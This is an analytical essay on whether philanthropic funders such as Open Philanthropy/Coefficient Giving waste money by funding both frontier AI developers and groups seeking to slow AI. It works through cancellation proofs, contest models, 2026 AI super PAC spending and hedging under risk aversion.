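# Funding both sides of one AI outcome: when diversified grants cancel out

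## Worldview diversification and outcomes that cannot be split

A few philanthropic funders have given money both to companies that build the most capable AI models and to people who want those companies to slow down or stop. In the best-known case, Open Philanthropy (2017), a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco, recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, in March 2017. The deal put Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, on OpenAI's board. In October, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). MIRI, then a research group, has since become one of the best-known advocates of an international halt to the development of more capable AI.

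The pairing is awkward because the world gets only one pace of AI development. If one grant speeds AI up and another slows it down by the same amount, the donor has paid twice for no change, and the money could have gone to fighting malaria instead. It is doubtful that this happened in 2017, since Open Philanthropy mainly wanted a say in OpenAI's approach to safety. But the sums have grown since then. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of grantmakers in the field, puts the same organisation's spending on AI safety at about $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026.

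A *frontier developer* is a company or laboratory that builds the most capable AI models. In 2017, Open Philanthropy thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted a similar description. A *slowdown advocate* is a group or person working to slow, pause or ban the development of more capable AI. The investor Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is a funder on that side. His priorities include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

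A funder that backs both camps can cite *worldview diversification*, the principle of dividing money among several sets of beliefs the funder finds plausible instead of betting everything on its best guess. Open Philanthropy developed the principle with causes like malaria and factory farming in mind. Some of the reasoning also applies to an outcome that everyone has to share, but much of it does not.

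### The foundation and its adviser

Most of the money belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter. The couple started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011, and according to their *Our Story*, it has given away more than $5 billion. It has no staff. Tuna said in a 2026 interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, that they set up a separate project with the charity evaluator GiveWell instead of hiring any. That project became Open Philanthropy, which according to GiveWell (2017) became independent in June 2017, three months after the OpenAI grant. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

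Recommending grants and awarding them are therefore separate roles. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* explains that its staff look for opportunities, investigate them and recommend grants, while the body that awards a grant may be the Good Ventures Foundation, a donor-advised fund or one of Coefficient's own charitable entities. The separation is far from complete, since Tuna chairs both of Coefficient's boards and Moskovitz sits on both. The foundation can also overrule its adviser. When Good Ventures dropped a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, it made clear that the decision was its own and not the staff's.

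Other donors have become a significant source of money, supplying over $200 million in 2025 by Tuna's figure. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that, since the name change, each of its programmes has been a fund that outsiders can join separately. Tuna and Moskovitz have diversified, unlike an outsider who joins only the AI fund, so it is mainly their portfolio that could work against itself.

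### Why spread the money at all

Karnofsky made the case for worldview diversification in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. He defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. People with different worldviews may disagree about facts, morality, or method (such as how far to trust a calculation whose inputs are mostly guesses), and it can be very hard to tell which of these is causing the disagreement.

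The worked example compares bed nets with campaigns for caged hens. GiveWell then estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save one year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to change corporate policy spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, at one cent each. Anybody who values a hen's year as highly as a person's should then find the campaigns 10,000 times better than nets. If they value a person's year 100 times as much, the campaigns are still 100 times better. Somebody who thinks that hens do not suffer in any way that matters would find the campaigns worthless. The two causes are about equally good only within a narrow range of ratios between the value of a person's year and a hen's, and there is no particular reason to expect the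 true ratio to fall in that range.

Karnofsky agreed that a foundation has less reason than an investor to fear a total loss, since it does not go bankrupt if its grants do no good, but he did not conclude that it should put all its money behind one worldview. There is a decent case for doing so. If one worldview looks 10,000 times better than the others, even a 1% chance that it is right makes it 100 times better in expectation. But after allowing for doubt about the whole method of calculation, Karnofsky tended to rate the plausible worldviews as roughly similar in expected value. He also thought that returns diminish quickly. His rough guess was that in a field like AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice the good.

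The essay's main calculation depends on that guess. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a grant of a fixed size does X good under nine of them and 5X under the tenth. One grant to each does 5X + 9X = 14X. Ten grants to the best one do only twice as much good as a single grant, or 2 × 5X = 10X, so spreading the money does 40% more good. The advantage is larger if the estimates contain large mistakes. Suppose a grant under one worldview really does 1,000X and a grant under another does nothing, but nobody knows which worldviews these are. Spreading is certain to fund the 1,000X worldview and does at least 1,008X in total, while giving all ten grants to the apparent best does about 208X on average.

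The essay has a different argument for readers who doubt that hen-years and human years belong on one scale. It treats the worldviews as people with fixed and incompatible values who bargain before they know which of them will be rich. They would plausibly agree that whoever ends up with vastly more than the others must put something into everybody's favourite cause. On the ten-for-two guess, the agreement halves the good the money does for the rich person's own cause and gives everybody else a full grant instead of nothing. With ten people and equal odds of being the rich one, each can expect 0.2 grants' worth of good without the agreement (a tenth of two) and 1 with it.

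Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement of the policy, names four worldviews:

- Global Health and Wellbeing, which looks for measurable gains, often among the world's poorest people.
- Global Catastrophic Risk, concerned with unlikely events that could do extraordinary or permanent harm.
- Scientific and Technological Progress, which bets on improvements in discovery and innovation that compound.
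- An Animal-Inclusive worldview, which counts the welfare of non-human animals.

Since 2016, Coefficient has shifted its emphasis to the lack of a common scale. Its worldviews disagree about what kind of thing matters at all, so there may be no neutral way to call one better than another. Coefficient concedes that this position is controversial in philosophy. It offers diminishing returns as an argument for people who do believe in a common scale, and no longer makes the bargaining argument. In practice, it generally allocates money by how credible each worldview seems overall, and accepts that the result will not maximise the good by any single standard. Critics have attacked this practice even where no two of the causes conflict.

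The remaining reasons are practical. A funder with staff in several fields has *option value*, meaning it can move money quickly when its beliefs change. It can also apply lessons from one field to another. Variety makes the organisation a better place to work and makes blind spots less likely. Karnofsky had also mentioned that working on familiar causes as well as strange ones helps a funder's reputation, because reporters find its motives easier to understand, and that a track record with many separate bets is useful.

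Coefficient uses worldview diversification to allocate large amounts across cause areas, and thinks that smaller donors, or people with more conviction, can sensibly stick to one area. The 2016 essay went further and ruled the method out for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year. Donors of that size never give enough to reach diminishing returns, so someone who splits $10,000 between a frontier developer and a slowdown advocate needs a different justification.

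### Nets, hens and the pace of AI

In August 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant ever, $276 million given jointly with GiveWell to the Against Malaria Foundation. Good Ventures supplied $212 million of the total, which will pay for 92 million bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* estimates that 46 million of those nets would not otherwise reach anybody, and that the nets will avert roughly 67,000 deaths. Those 46 million nets are the grant's *counterfactual effect* on net distribution, the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. Counterfactual effect matters a great deal for AI, because a company with plenty of other investors might have done the same thing without the donor's money.

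The same funder also pays for work on hen welfare. Coefficient Giving (2025) estimates that its work has improved the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals, largely through promises that its grantees won from corporations. Malaria nets in Congo do not undo those gains. People who survive malaria do go on to eat eggs, so the two causes affect each other slightly, but the money given under each worldview still achieves roughly what it was meant to. In a *divisible* case like this, someone who cares only about people may find the hen money useless but will hardly find it harmful. This holds even when the amounts are lopsided, as they are about to become. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts Coefficient's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion over three years. The hens lose only the money that might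 otherwise have gone to them.

Everyone lives with the same frontier AI models, released on the same dates, so nobody can make AI advance quickly for people who expect cures from it and slowly for people who expect a catastrophe. This makes the worldwide pace of frontier AI an *indivisible* outcome, meaning one that everyone shares and that no funder can set differently for different worldviews. A grant that changes the pace to suit one side does harm in the other side's view.

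An AI grant can affect more than the pace of AI development. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient's AI safety funding supports efforts to understand what frontier systems can do, develop technical and policy safeguards, and train people. A test that detects whether a model can help build a biological weapon is useful however fast AI develops. The difficulty therefore applies only to the part of a grant that changes the pace, which may be most of the grant or almost none of it.

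### Which of the reasons carry over

The argument from diminishing returns is weak when grants oppose each other. The total of 14X comes from adding up ten separate goods, and if the list includes both speeding up AI and slowing it down, one of the two must be subtracted. Diminishing returns can reduce the value of the next dollar for slowdown advocates to almost nothing. That would be a good reason to spend the dollar on bed nets, but not to give it to a frontier developer to speed up AI, because diminishing returns do not make the value of slowing AI negative.

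Uncertainty about whether slower AI development is better does not by itself justify funding both sides. If a funder thinks it 60% likely that slower is better, with equal stakes either way, one unit of slowing is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and one unit of speeding is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. At 50%, both are worth nothing. For one funder with one scale of value, equal and opposite pushes on the same outcome can never both have positive expected value, so a funder who makes both grants needs at least one of them to do some good besides changing the pace.

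Without a common scale, that subtraction is no longer possible, but each worldview can still judge by its own standard whether it has gained anything. This is a problem for Coefficient's favourite argument, which otherwise looks like the better defence. Its rule gives each worldview a share of the money, and a share is worth having only if it buys something. If the two sides get equal sums and use them equally well, the pace stays where it was and neither worldview gains anything by its own standard.

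It is also unclear how much of the disagreement over pace comes from incomparable values. Someone enthusiastic about scientific progress and someone worried about global catastrophe could want different speeds, but Open Philanthropy filed both the OpenAI grant and the MIRI grant under potential risks from advanced AI. People who all want to avoid a disaster can still disagree about whether funding a leading laboratory helps. That disagreement is mostly about facts and strategy, so evidence can inform it.

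The bargain behind the veil of ignorance fails for a similar reason. A promise to fund everyone's cause does little for someone who wants to slow AI down if the rich party will spend just as much on speeding it up. The two would do better to agree that neither will spend anything on changing the pace of AI development.

Option value does carry over to outcomes that cannot be split, because a funder that knows people in both camps can change course faster than one that starts from scratch. The value of learning carries over too. Open Philanthropy listed a better understanding of AI research among the benefits it expected from working with OpenAI. But these reasons support a small commitment more readily than a large one. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on a cause, with part-time help from one to three colleagues, and rapidly diminishing returns to staff beyond that.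 With AI, the freedom to change course later is also worth less if the early grants have already helped to bring the outcome forward.

The track-record argument works only if the bets can fail independently. If a funder backs ten unrelated long shots and none succeeds, it has learned that it is probably doing something wrong. But if it funds both sides of one outcome, some grantee will look right whatever happens, so the funder learns very little about its own judgement from that success.

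The staff morale and reputation arguments for diversification do not depend on outcomes being divisible, but funding both sides can harm a funder's reputation as easily as help it. Coefficient Giving seems to see a similar risk in holding company shares. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Coefficient adopted a standard practice of donating any equity from its investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the foundation, so that its AI policy work would remain credibly independent of the companies it funds.

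## Cancellation: how opposing grants add up

Suppose a donor gives $10 million to slowdown advocates and $6 million to a frontier developer, and each million dollars delays or hastens the next generation of AI models by one day. The models then arrive four days late. The donor's *gross spending*, the total paid out in both directions, is $16 million. The *net push*, the change in the shared outcome after opposing effects cancel, is a four-day delay. A single $4 million grant to the slowdown advocates would have caused the same delay, so the other $12 million had no net effect on the pace of AI.

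*Cancellation* is spending whose effect on a shared outcome is undone by other spending in the same portfolio. Both the developer's $6 million and the $6 million the donor spent on slowing AI count as wasted, because together they left the outcome where it started.

In practice, the number of days by which each dollar delays or speeds up AI varies. Let g(x) be the delay from x dollars spent on slowing AI, and let h(z) be the speed-up from z dollars spent on accelerating it. The net delay is g(x) − h(z), and a negative value means AI arrives earlier.

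### Why one side is always cheaper

If grants affect the outcome only through their net push, a donor who funds both sides can always get the same outcome for less money by funding only one.

To prove this, assume that g and h start at zero, always rise with spending and have no jumps. Suppose a portfolio has money on both sides, and the money for slowing has the larger effect. The net push, g(x) − h(z), is more than zero and less than g(x). As spending on slowing goes from 0 to x, the delay passes through every value between 0 and g(x), so some amount x′, smaller than x, gives g(x′) = g(x) − h(z). A donor who spends x′ on slowing and nothing on the other side gets the same pace of AI. This saves z + (x − x′), which is all of the opposing grant and part of the favoured one. If the money for speeding up has the larger effect, the same argument works with the roles swapped. If the effects are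 equal, the donor can get the same outcome by spending nothing.

This works even if the donor does not know which direction is good, because the cheaper portfolio leads to the same pace as the split.

Karnofsky's case for spreading money rested mainly on diminishing returns, but they do not justify the split here. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of g or h except that they rise without jumps. Suppose that the effect in days is the square root of the spending in millions. Grants of $100 million for slowing and $36 million against it then have effects of 10 and 6 days, which leaves a delay of 4 days. The donor could have bought that delay for $16 million, so $120 million of the $136 million was wasted. With constant returns of one day per million, the same two grants would have wasted $72 million. When both sides face the same diminishing returns, the waste is always at least twice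 the smaller grant.

A neglected side offers more *leverage*, which is how much a funder's next dollar changes the outcome. After $100 million in grants to slow AI, another million adds about 0.05 days of delay, while the first million for the developer removes a full day. That is twenty times the leverage, so a donor who wants AI delayed should be especially careful not to fund the developer.

### What the proof takes for granted

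The proof is short because it assumes a lot. Any real case in which funding both sides makes sense has to break at least one of these assumptions:

- The donor values the grants only for their effect on the pace of AI. The OpenAI grant also came with a board seat, which might be useful at any pace.
- The grants really do push in opposite directions. It isn't obvious that money for a frontier developer always speeds AI up.
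- More money for one side always moves the outcome further that way. A campaign that irritates voters may do the opposite.
- Each side's effect depends only on its own spending. Two grants may achieve something together that neither could alone, for example if outside protests make managers listen to a safety team inside the company.
- The donor can make a grant of any size. If the smallest workable campaign causes ten days of delay, a donor who wants exactly four may have no single grant that will do.
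- The donor knows the effects in advance. Otherwise a single grant that matches the split on average may do better or worse than the split in particular circumstances.
- Nobody else changes their spending in response.
- One person or organisation controls both grants. Two donors who disagree can't save money by moving it from one to the other.

When separate people pay for the two sides, the waste can go on even if everybody sees it. McMurray (2025), in *The Invisible Hand of Politics*, models politics as a tug of war in which efforts in opposite directions exactly offset each other. Each citizen's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and their ideal, plus the square of their effort. Suppose policy stands at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and one citizen wants 0 while the other wants 10. In equilibrium both pull with a force of 5, which adds 25 to each citizen's loss, and the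 policy stays at 5. Either citizen alone would pull with a force of only 2.5 and move the policy halfway to their ideal. Both would be better off if they stopped, although McMurray doubts that a promise to stop would be credible.

The problem gets worse when everyone becomes better at politics. If each unit of effort becomes twice as effective, the citizens exert more of it and the total cost quadruples, but the policy still doesn't change.

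In the basic model, the struggle settles on the average of what the citizens want, which is also the policy that maximises their combined welfare. But a single foundation can find its own compromise without funding grantees to oppose each other. McMurray suggests that the model also fits conflicts within one person, such as a student torn between homework and video games. A foundation with several worldviews is in a somewhat similar position, but it can decline to make a grant, whereas the student can't make an appetite go away.

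### When shares of spending decide the winner

Elections and lobbying rarely work by simple subtraction, since what another million does for a campaign depends on how much its opponents have spent. Economists call these situations *contests*, and the usual model of them comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, introduces it with two political parties that buy advertising. If one side spends x and the other spends z, the first side's chance of winning is its share of the total:

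p = x/(x + z)

If neither side spends anything, each has an even chance. The variable p can also represent a share of the prize, such as how close a law comes to what one side wanted.

Cutting both sides' spending by the same proportion leaves p unchanged. If both sides multiply their spending by λ, then λx/(λx + λz) = x/(x + z). Campaigns of $30 million and $70 million give the first side a 30% chance, and so do campaigns of $3 million and $7 million. A donor who pays for both campaigns in full can therefore save almost all of the money without changing either side's chances.

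Rivals who each pay for their own campaign can't do this by themselves. Suppose that winning is worth V to each of them, and that the first side spends x and the other spends z. The first side chooses x to maximise Vx/(x + z) − x, its expected winnings minus its spending. Setting the derivative to zero gives Vz/(x + z)² = 1, so it keeps spending until the last dollar adds one dollar to its expected winnings. The other side's condition is Vx/(x + z)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if x = z. Substituting x for z gives Vx/(4x²) = 1, so x = V/4.

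Each side spends $25 million competing for a prize worth $100 million and has an even chance of winning. Together they spend half the prize's value. After costs, each side can expect $25 million, compared with $50 million if neither had spent anything.

An outside funder may not change this equilibrium. Suppose it gives each side $10 million. If the regular donors on each side still want their campaign to have $25 million in total, they will cut their own contributions to $15 million per side. The funder will have spent $20 million without changing the result.

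Equal gifts help the weaker side if the other donors don't react. Suppose outsiders spend $10 million on a campaign to slow AI and $90 million against it, so the campaign's chance of success is p = 10/100 = 0.10. A funder who hopes to stay neutral then gives $10 million to each side. This raises p to 20/120, or about 0.167, an increase of two thirds.

Funding both sides was also a poor way to raise the weaker side's chance of success. An extra $8 million for that side alone would have given it the same 0.167 chance (18/108) for less than half the money. Giving it all $20 million would have raised its chance to 0.25 (30/120).

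The equal gifts help the weaker side because each extra dollar changes the odds more when given to that side. At the starting point, another $1 million for slowing raises its chance by about 0.9 percentage points, while another $1 million against lowers it by about 0.1. To leave the odds unchanged, the funder would have to match the existing ratio, giving $1 million for slowing and $9 million against. Giving nothing would also leave the odds unchanged, at no cost.

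The same waste occurs with other numbers. If outsiders spend x on the first side and z on the second, gifts of a and b change the first side's odds from x/z to (x + a)/(z + b). If this improves the first side's odds, a single gift to it of c = z(x + a)/(z + b) − x produces the same odds. This gift is always smaller than a, because z/(z + b) is less than one. In the example, c = 90 × 20/100 − 10 = 8. A Tullock contest violates the assumption that each side's effect depends only on its own spending, but splitting the money is still wasteful as long as outsiders fund both campaigns.

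Whether equal gifts tilt the odds depends on the choice of model. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' spending:

p = 1/(1 + e^(k(z − x)))

Here k measures how much the spending matters. Adding the same amount to both sides leaves z − x the same, so equal gifts cancel exactly and the original proof applies unchanged. The table compares the models using k = 0.04, one of Hirshleifer's values, with spending in millions of dollars.

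| Spending for slowing / against | Chance of slowing, Tullock | Chance of slowing, Hirshleifer |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders only: 10 / 90 | 0.100 | 0.039 |
| 10 more for each side: 20 / 100 | 0.167 | 0.039 |
| 8 more for slowing only: 18 / 90 | 0.167 | 0.053 |
| 20 more for slowing only: 30 / 90 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| Both sides cut by half: 5 / 45 | 0.100 | 0.168 |

Hirshleifer thought Tullock's version had a serious flaw. If neither side is spending, a single dollar raises a side's chance from 50% to 100%, so it is never stable for both sides to spend nothing. It can be stable in the difference version, for example when k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100. Hirshleifer expected the difference version to suit struggles in which information is imperfect and the loser keeps something. AI politics looks more like that, since a policy still has a chance even if nobody has bought advertisements for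 it. But a funder doesn't have to choose between the models, because in both, $20 million for one side does more for that side than $10 million for each.

### Pulling the rope sideways

In *Policy Tug-O-War*, a blog post that Econlib (2007) quoted, the economist Robin Hanson compares political debate to a tug of war. He imagines a space of possible policies with thousands or millions of dimensions. Debate takes place along very few of them, such as higher or lower taxes and more or less regulation. These are the ropes, and most people pick one and pull. Hanson cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension explains 85% of the variation in votes in the US Congress.

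Hanson advises pulling the rope sideways. Few people will resist, because few have a stake in that direction. Improvements are also easier to find there, since hardly anyone has looked. The main ropes are hard to move, and Hanson thinks you should have little confidence that you know better than everyone else which way to pull them. With taxes, for example, he would leave the overall rate and the share paid by the rich as they are, and ask whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income. But both teams may suspect you of disloyalty, and getting anybody's attention is harder.

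If the main dispute in AI is whether to go faster or slower, testing models for dangerous abilities is a way to improve safety without taking either side. A grant can also affect both pace and safety. We can write its effect as a pair of numbers, with delay first and safety at any given pace second. A grant to a developer that agrees to more testing might have the effect (−1, 1), and a grant to a slowdown advocate that also does useful technical research might have the effect (1, 1). Together they come to (0, 2), because the effects on pace cancel and the effects on safety add up. This is a legitimate reason to fund both, although a donor should first check whether a grant with the effect (0, 2) costs less, since it wouldn't fund opposing effects on pace.

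Some funders might back both camps to look independent. In *To Oppose Polarization, Tug Sideways*, Hanson discusses pundits who do something similar, occasionally siding with their opponents to show that they think for themselves. He accepts that this may help, but would rather they took positions that don't align with either side of the usual political divisions.

In *Expand vs fight in social justice, fertility, bioconservatism, & AI risk*, Hanson (2019) counts AI risk among the subjects that people treat as fights between "us" and "them" when they could be looking for ways to expand what is possible. His advice is least persuasive to someone who believes that the pace of AI development itself matters most. If you expect the next few generations of AI to kill everyone, better incident reports are a poor substitute for a halt. Hanson would probably reply that people are too eager for this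 kind of fight.

A sideways pull may also eventually draw opposition. New York's RAISE Act is a fairly good example of such a pull, because it sets safety rules for frontier developers without limiting how fast they can work. Its co-author, the state legislator Alex Bores, ran for Congress in 2026, and the AI industry spent millions of dollars to stop him.

### The AI money in the 2026 midterms

Most of that money came from a *super PAC*, a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network that would support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. It wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South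 Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors.

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's super PAC (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). The company has also given millions to Public First Action, a non-profit in the network, on condition that none of it goes towards elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). In July Public First Action started a $15 million project to win support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026).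 Public First is not strictly a slowdown advocate, since one of its main backers is a frontier developer. The two networks are fighting over regulation, and it is uncertain how much the result will change the pace of AI.

A third group, Innovation Council Action, nominally joined Leading the Future's side in March 2026. Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* reported that former White House official Taylor Budowich founded it to back politicians who support President Trump's AI agenda. Nearly three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* reported surprisingly little activity from the group, while five other AI super PACs had together spent more than $44 million. Innovation Council Action is a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors, but Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David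 Sacks’ VC firm*, found from a company filing that two of its three directors are senior executives at the investment firm of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser.

AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count by the tracker Tech Influence Watch that Stan cites. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts contributions from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million across both camps.

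The biggest fight was over Bores, in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. (Sledge, working from Federal Election Commission records, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million.) If only spending mattered, Tullock's formula would give Bores a 65% chance of winning (15/23.1). He came second, but one race can't refute a formula that gave him a 35% chance of losing. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so both networks may have spent heavily to influence a choice between two candidates who were not very far apart on AI.

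A single donor paying for both campaigns could have reached the same 65% by spending $1.5 million for Bores and $810,000 against him. No such donor seems to have existed, and neither network could safely cut its spending alone.

These are small sums by the standards of Tullock's model. Campaign Legal Center values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. If favourable rules were worth $10 billion to each side, only 1% of one of those companies, each side would spend $2.5 billion under the V/4 result. Leading the Future began with $100 million. Perhaps each donor hopes that the others will pay. Or money may not sway political outcomes very much. Corchón allows for this with a more general formula, p = x^m/(x^m + z^m), in which a smaller m means that spending matters less. Each rival then spends mV/4. For a $10 billion prize to attract $100 million from each side, m would have to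 be 0.04. With m that low, Public First's advantage in New York would have raised Bores's chance from 50% to 50.6%. On those numbers, a donor would waste nearly all the money by funding both sides and would hardly do better by funding only one.

The money could even backfire. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same night, so Graham might have lost anyway. But if voters dislike a candidate for having the industry's support, more money does not always push further in the same direction.

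Both networks also spend money to support both political parties. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting MAGA, Trump's political movement, and another that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". By the third quarter, groups that favour AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

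Whether grants to both parties cancel out depends on what the donor wants. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Public First's bipartisan committee sent $740,000 to its Democratic arm and $300,000 to its Republican one. If a dollar helps either party equally, a donor who cares only about control of Congress should see $600,000 as wasted, because giving $440,000 to the Democratic arm alone would have had the same effect. But a donor who cares only about AI rules can count the full $1.04 million as supporting the same goal.

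## Hedging: when a split lowers risk and when it only costs money

A funder that isn't sure whether slower AI is better might describe its grants to both sides as a hedge. A *hedge* is a holding or grant that does well when the rest of the portfolio does badly. Fire insurance, the usual example, costs a homeowner a little every year and pays out a lot if the house burns down.

An investor who buys 100 shares in a company and also bets on a fall in the price of 100 shares in the same company has no exposure to it, because any gain on one position is offset by a loss on the other. Traders call this being flat. The investor could have been flat without paying two sets of fees by making neither trade.

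A useful hedge improves the bad case by more than it worsens the good one. Opposing AI grants don't do this. If a funder has paid to slow AI down, a second grant to speed it up helps if slowing AI was a mistake, but does just as much harm if slowing it was right. The funder could have had the same protection by making its first grant smaller.

### Ten million dollars and a 60% guess

Suppose a funder has $10 million and thinks there is a 60% chance that slowing AI is good and a 40% chance that it is equally bad. Each million moves the pace of AI by one unit, which is worth +1 in the right direction and −1 in the wrong one. Spending everything on slowing AI has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

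The funder might instead split the money in proportion to its confidence, giving $6 million to slowing and $4 million to speeding up. The net push is then two units of slowing, with an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. This improves the worst result from −10 to −2, but spending $2 million on slowing alone gives the same +2 or −2 in the same circumstances and leaves $8 million for something else. At the rate GiveWell estimates for the August 2026 grant, spending that $8 million on bed nets would avert about 1,900 deaths.

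Suppose that if slowing AI is a mistake, it's because cures for diseases arrive later. As a real hedge, the funder could pay for medical research that doesn't need frontier AI. Say each million spent this way is worth half a unit if slowing AI was a mistake and, for simplicity, nothing if it wasn't.

| Grants, in millions of dollars | If slowing is good | If slowing is bad | Expected value | Money left |
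|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for slowing | +10 | −10 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 6 for slowing, 4 for speeding up | +2 | −2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 for slowing | +2 | −2 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 6 for slowing, 4 for medical research | +6 | −4 | 2.0 | 0 |

Funding the medical research cuts the worst loss from 10 to 4 and leaves the expected value at 2. If the research had a slightly lower return, the funder would give up some expected value for that protection, as people do when they buy insurance. The opposing grant reduces the expected value by four fifths and protects the funder no better than leaving the money in the bank.

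### Should a funder dislike risk at all?

Most people's caution about money comes from diminishing returns. A 2020 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review illustrates this with burgers. Someone who has eaten three gets little out of a fourth, and may sensibly prefer one burger for certain to a 50% chance of four. Saving lives is different, because the fourth person wants to live as much as the first. A 50% chance of saving four people therefore looks better than saving one for certain, since it saves two on average.

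The forum post *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* starts from a similar idea. One altruist's money is a tiny share of what the world's philanthropists have, so doubling it should do about twice as much good. Coefficient Giving also tells philanthropists to aim for the highest expected impact. Tomasik (2013) thinks that donors to large charities with plenty of room to grow should be roughly risk-neutral and shouldn't diversify. He recommends the opposite for small start-up charities, because returns diminish quickly there and a donor learns from backing several projects.

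The argument that relies on a donor giving only a tiny share of a cause's money is weaker for a donor who supplies much of it, as the forum post acknowledges. Coefficient probably spends enough on AI safety for this to matter.

Some philosophers go further and argue that rational people don't have to be risk-neutral, even about goodness itself. *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, defends people who choose two units of utility for certain over a 50% chance of five, even though the gamble is worth 2.5 units on average.

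In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) expresses this attitude as a formula. It takes the worst result and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function of that improvement's probability. A cautious person might square the probability, so an 80% chance of an improvement gets a weight of 0.64 and a 40% chance gets only 0.16.

Buchak uses the formula to defend splitting in some cases. A donor has $200 for two charities, and each $100 does either one or two units of good, depending on how effective the charity is. Suppose exactly one of the two is the more effective kind, and each is equally likely to be that one. Giving everything to one charity does either two or four units of good, and splitting does three for certain. With squared probabilities, giving to one charity is worth 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5 and splitting is worth 3. If the charities'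 chances are independent, splitting is worth about 2.6, still more than giving to one. One of Buchak's examples is research into Alzheimer's disease, where rival programmes depend on different theories of the cause.

Grants that push the pace of AI in opposite directions can't guarantee a gain. Equal grants guarantee zero, and so does keeping the money. For the funder with the 60% guess, squaring turns the 60% chance into a weight of 0.36. Putting $10 million into slowing is then worth −10 + 0.36 × 20 = −2.8. The 6/4 split and the $2 million grant are each worth −2 + 0.36 × 4 = −0.56. Making no grants is worth 0, so a funder this cautious should fund neither side. A bolder funder, who gives the 60% chance a weight above one half, should put all $10 million into slowing, so the split is never better than both alternatives.

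The funder may also doubt the 60% figure. Buchak considers people who dislike not knowing the odds. At the extreme, they judge each choice by its lowest expected value across all the probabilities they find plausible. If the plausible range is 40% to 80%, the expected value of $10 million for slowing is between −2 and 6, and that of the split is between −0.4 and 1.2. The split has the higher minimum, but doing nothing is again better than either.

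Whether to split also depends on where other people put their money. If everybody else already gives to one charity, Buchak thinks a cautious donor should give everything to the other, to protect the combined portfolio. A funder who believes that investors have bet heavily on fast AI could use this argument to justify funding slowdown advocates, but it would be a poor argument for adding to the investors' side.

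### Caution about one's own contribution

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, think that much of the appeal of diversifying comes from donors' caution about their own contribution, and that this isn't a purely benevolent concern. In their example, a donor named Mustafa has $1,000 to give to two health charities, each with a 50% chance of doing no net good. Splitting the money reduces his chance of achieving nothing to perhaps 25%. This comforts Mustafa, but it doesn't show that the world is better off.

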